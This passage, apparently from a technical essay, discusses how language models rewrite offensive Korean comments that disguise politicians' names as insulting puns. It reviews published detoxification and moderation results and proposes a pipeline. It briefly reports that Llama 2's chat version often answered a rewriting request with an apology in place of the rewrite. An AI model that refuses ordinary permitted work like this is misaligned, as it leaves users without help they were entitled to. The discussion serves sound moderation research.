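Every joint score rose, but the lists may not explain the whole gain, since only the longer instruction mentioned keeping the meaning. GPT-4.1-mini's rewrites became more similar to the originals and more toxic, as one might expect after a request to change less. Most of its gain in joint score comes from chrF, which measures overlap with human rewrites. Without chrF, the product of its average scores rises only from 0.61 to 0.63. GPT-3.5-turbo's gain is more convincing, because non-toxicity and similarity both rose by 0.16.

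The test data contained only explicit offence, and a few common swear words produced most of the matches. We can therefore learn little from the averages about rare expressions such as name puns.

For a name pun, "remove" would also be the wrong instruction, because the model would delete the mention of the person. An entry needs the altered form, the real name and the implication. For example, 문죄인 stands for Moon Jae-in and contains the word for "criminal". A moderator could add such an entry in a minute without retraining the model. Korean attaches particles directly to names, so the program would have to search inside words, as El Attar and colleagues did for Chinese and Japanese.

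A list catches only the puns that somebody has entered. To catch new ones, a program could split Korean blocks into letters and flag any string that is one letter away from a politician's name. It would find 문죄인 without an entry, but it would also flag typing errors and ordinary phrases. For example, the question 무엇이 문제인가 ("what is the problem?") contains 문제인, which differs from Moon's name by a single vowel. Matches should therefore be checked before the program inserts a name.

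The instruction can also include worked examples, as in the *GemDetox* system, which marks words on a toxic-word list as well. According to the paper's abstract, the examples raised the joint score by 0.081 and step-by-step prompting raised it by 0.088. Both gains are relative to a four-billion-parameter model that used neither technique, so they include the effect of switching to a model three times as large. The scores at each stage on development data separate these effects better.

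| Stage | Nine languages with human-written pairs | Six languages without |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, no examples | 0.562 | 0.514 |
| 4 billion, with examples | 0.584 | 0.499 |
| 12 billion, with examples | 0.643 | 0.585 |
| 12 billion, with examples and step-by-step prompting | 0.650 | 0.592 |
| The same after two more rounds of training | 0.692 | 0.642 |

With the small model, the examples raised the score by 0.022 in the first group of languages and lowered it by 0.015 in the second. Step-by-step prompting raised it by only 0.007 in each group. Most of the improvement came from the larger model and the extra training, and none of these stages isolates the effect of marking the words.

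The system finds its examples by comparing meanings, which would not help much with puns. For a comment that alters Moon's name and says he should live in public housing, it would retrieve other comments about housing, not other altered names. Searching by spelling would be more useful.

If the examples included altered names, they might help more with puns on names than they did with the disguised swearing that Lee and colleagues tested, because restoring a name's spelling also removes the insult.

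### Explaining the offence before rewriting

A model can also explain what is offensive before it writes the neutral sentence. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so an explanation that mentions Moon Jae-in makes the rewrite more likely to include his correct name.

Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) built an early system of this kind, DetoxLLM, which they describe in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*. They had ChatGPT write the pairs and the explanations, using comments from Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter. They then tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and two much smaller models, BART and T5, and tested them on text from other platforms. The table gives joint scores out of 100.

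| Model | Instruction, then rewrite | Instruction, explanation, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.5 | 54.8 |
| BART | 43.2 | 32.7 |
| T5 | 40.9 | 28.9 |

Writing an explanation before the rewrite helped Llama 2 but hurt the smaller models, whose rewrites became less similar to the originals. BART's similarity score fell from 52 to 38. A version of BART trained to turn offensive sentences directly into neutral ones, with no instruction or explanation, scored 57.9, higher than anything in the table. On the ParaDetox test set, however, explaining first lowered Llama 2's score slightly, from 55.1 to 54.5.

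One reason may be that the explanations were often incomplete. Human raters gave 86% of Llama 2's explanations the top mark for relevance, but only 69% the top mark for comprehensiveness, which included identifying the toxic terms. An explanation that leaves out an altered name will not help the model correct that name, and one that names the wrong person could make the rewrite worse.

Later evidence is also modest. The four-step prompt in *GemDetox* descends from this idea and accounts for the gain of 0.007. Qwen3-8B did better on Chinese puns when it wrote out its reasoning. That task is closer to the problem of name puns, and the result suggests that explanations are worth testing on models of about that size.

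Even if the explanation doesn't improve the rewrite, a moderator can use it to see whether the model missed the name or recognized it and copied the pun anyway.

### Background on people and nicknames

A model's explanation can draw only on its training data, so the model needs outside information to explain a pun on last week's news. *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks up such information for moderators judging comments from another culture. The system classifies comments as offensive or not, but does not rewrite them.

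First, GPT-4o picks out expressions in the headline and comment that a foreigner might not understand, searches the web for them and writes a short factual note in English. Three copies of GPT-4o then judge the comment using the note. If all three agree, their judgment is used. Otherwise, three people from outside Korea read the same note and decide by majority.

The instruction for writing the notes includes a sample about "Dori Dori", a mocking nickname for President Yoon Suk-yeol. The sample explains that the nickname refers to his habit of moving his head from side to side. The researchers included it to show the kind of note they wanted. One note that the system itself produced explains that "Jeongeun" in a sarcastic comment is the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un. That is a step towards handling name puns, although the comment spells his given name normally.

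Park and colleagues tested the system on 171 comments they had selected from KOLD. It reached 78% accuracy, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone. The 7-point lead is about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent samples, so it could be due to chance. People had to judge only 28 of the comments.

The gains came from comments that depended on Korean attitudes or internet culture. On the 61 comments that depended on cultural knowledge, such as the names of organizations, accuracy fell from 78% to 75%, a difference of about two comments. This result does not show that the system helps with the factual knowledge that name puns often require.

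A smaller experiment tested the notes themselves on 12 comments. With the notes, the accuracy of three non-Korean participants rose from 22% to 61%, and that of three copies of GPT-4o rose from 67% to 92%. The participants judged the comments first without the notes and then with them, so some of their improvement may come from seeing the comments twice.

For rewriting, a short note about the name is probably better than a summary of the whole article, since summaries did not help the models that Yu and colleagues tested on political comments. F1, measured against the study's automatic labels, rose by about three points with a definition of offensive language adapted to politics, but fell by about one with the definition, summary and examples together.

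Notes also need careful wording. A search for 문죄인 could well return partisan pages that present it as fact that Moon is a criminal, so the note should attribute that accusation to the critics who use the form.

### Adding name puns to the training pairs

New training pairs take more work than notes or lists, because people have to collect and check them and then tune the model again. Neither Jeon and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report an experiment that adds name-pun pairs. In the nearest tested case, tuning on KOTOX, the dataset of disguised Korean sentences, made small models better at recovering and detoxifying the text.

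KOTOX also provides some evidence that training on unusual spellings need not harm performance on normal text. After Lee and colleagues tuned a multilingual toxicity classifier on disguised sentences, it scored 96.30 on plain ones, slightly higher than after tuning on plain sentences. However, they tested detection, and a rewriting model could still learn to change names that need no correction.

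A developer could use spelling rules to generate candidate name puns, much as the researchers generated KOTOX's disguises. A Korean block has 19 possible initial consonants, 21 vowels and 28 endings, counting the absence of a final consonant as one. Changing one letter gives 18 + 20 + 27 = 65 alternatives per block, or 195 for a name of three blocks. Most will be meaningless, but the developer can use a dictionary to find those that contain a word, then ask a Korean speaker to select the ones that work as insults.

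The pairs should include invented people as well as real politicians. Otherwise the model could memorize famous puns without learning to compare an altered name with the original. The pairs should also include friendly nicknames, ordinary misspellings and phrases such as 문제인가, as examples where the model should not insert a politician's name.

Adding about 320 pairs with puns to K/DA's 6,055 training pairs would make them 5% of the total. With the invented probabilities from the earlier example, the corrected names would then account for about 17% of the total loss at the start of training, compared with 0.4% when one pair in 1,000 contains a pun. GEM's reward for meaning could not replace these pairs, because it favours leaving the pun unchanged.

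A developer can check whether the new pairs work by tuning one model with them and one without, then running both on the name-pun test, using people and puns that do not appear in the training data.

The pairs will also need updating. K/DA's search of current forum comments could supply new forms if the neutral sentences came from political discussion. It is hard to say how often the pairs should be updated. Yu and colleagues trained classifiers on five Korean datasets, the newest from March 2022. The classifiers' combined vote marked 62% of political comments from 2024 as offensive, while general models given only instructions marked 83%.

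The age of the data may explain some of that gap, but the choice of dataset also mattered a great deal. The classifier trained on KOLD agreed with the study's overall vote on 87% of comments, while one trained on KODOLI, another old dataset, agreed on only 43%. A developer could measure the effect of age more directly by testing one unchanged model on new puns from each month.

### Larger models, human reviewers and the writer

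A small model can rewrite the ordinary comments and pass the doubtful ones to a larger model or a person. Suppose one comment in 50 contains a name pun, and a detector finds 90% of the puns but also flags 2% of the other comments. In 10,000 comments, it would correctly flag 180 puns, miss 20, and wrongly flag 196 other comments. A larger model could filter out many of the false alarms, leaving people with perhaps 200 comments to check.

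Doubtful cases are hard to identify. Park and colleagues treated disagreement among three copies of GPT-4o as a sign of doubt, but the copies were wrong on 31 of the 143 comments on which they agreed. Combining three different models didn't help. They agreed less often, and their unanimous verdicts were right 72% of the time, compared with 75% for the copies of GPT-4o. Three copies of a small model that all miss a pun would also agree, so comparing the letters in a name is a better way to find doubtful cases.

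The larger model may refuse to process the comment. In tests by Khondaker and colleagues, the chat version of Llama 2 produced non-toxic text 98% of the time, but its similarity score was only 20 out of 100 because it often answered with an apology. That model is old, but a pipeline should still count a refusal as an unresolved case, even though a toxicity classifier would approve the text.

A toxicity classifier used as the final check can also reject good rewrites. El Attar and colleagues report one output, "dmvs are unbelievable", that matches the human reference almost exactly but received a joint score of 0.0006. Its similarity and overlap scores must have been high, so the classifier presumably rated this harmless complaint as toxic.

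Human reviewers of Korean name puns should be Korean speakers if possible. The non-Korean reviewers in the LLM-C3MOD study averaged 73% accuracy on the 28 comments that reached them, even with the notes. Korean annotators averaged 89% across KOLD, but the comparison is biased in their favor because their own votes helped determine the correct answers and the comments they labeled were probably easier.

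The person who wrote a pun is usually the best judge of what it meant. El Attar and colleagues recommend suggesting rewrites rather than imposing them, partly because automatic correction could violate freedom of speech. A writer who sees the suggestion before posting can correct a wrong name or choose a version that keeps the criticism. Some writers will refuse the rewrite, especially if they chose the pun to get past a filter. The website then has to apply its ordinary rules to the original comment.

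The system can also warn the writer when a rewrite may have changed the meaning. DetoxLLM uses a separate classifier for this, which was right on 83% of test pairs, compared with 79% for a similar classifier trained on general paraphrases. The classifier could still miss a wrong name, so a developer should add an exact check of the name.

### One name pun from detection to final check

The following procedure combines these remedies, using the comment "Send your family to live in public housing, Moon 'Criminal'" as an example. Researchers have tested some of its parts separately, mostly on other kinds of offence, but the combination is a proposal.

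1. **Detect the altered name.** A program splits the comment into Korean letters and finds that 문죄인 is one vowel away from 문재인, which is on its list of politicians' names.
2. **Identify the person and the implication.** The program looks up the altered form in its list of known puns. If there is no entry, a larger model reads the article's headline, searches the web and drafts a note: "This form refers to Moon Jae-in. Critics use it to call him a criminal." If the evidence doesn't settle who the writer meant, the comment goes to a person.
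3. **Choose what the pun should become.** With the real name in place, the taunt about housing still makes sense, so the default applies and the program restores the name. For "Moon 'Criminal' must resign", it would also prepare a version that keeps the criticism.
4. **Rewrite the comment.** The small model receives the comment, the note and an instruction to use the full name and leave the rest of the message alone. The expected result is "Send your family to live in public housing, Moon Jae-in."
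5. **Check the result.** The program confirms that 문재인 appears, that 문죄인 does not, and that the rest of the comment is unchanged. All three published rewrites, including the K/DA model's "Mr. Moon", would fail this check. After a failure, a larger model tries once, and then a person takes over. A comment that also contained swearing would need a looser comparison of the remaining text.
6. **Ask the writer.** The website shows the original and the suggestion side by side, and the writer can accept the suggestion, edit it or ask for the version that keeps the criticism. If the writer confirms what the pun meant, a moderator adds it to the list and sets it aside for either the next round of training or the next test, but not both.
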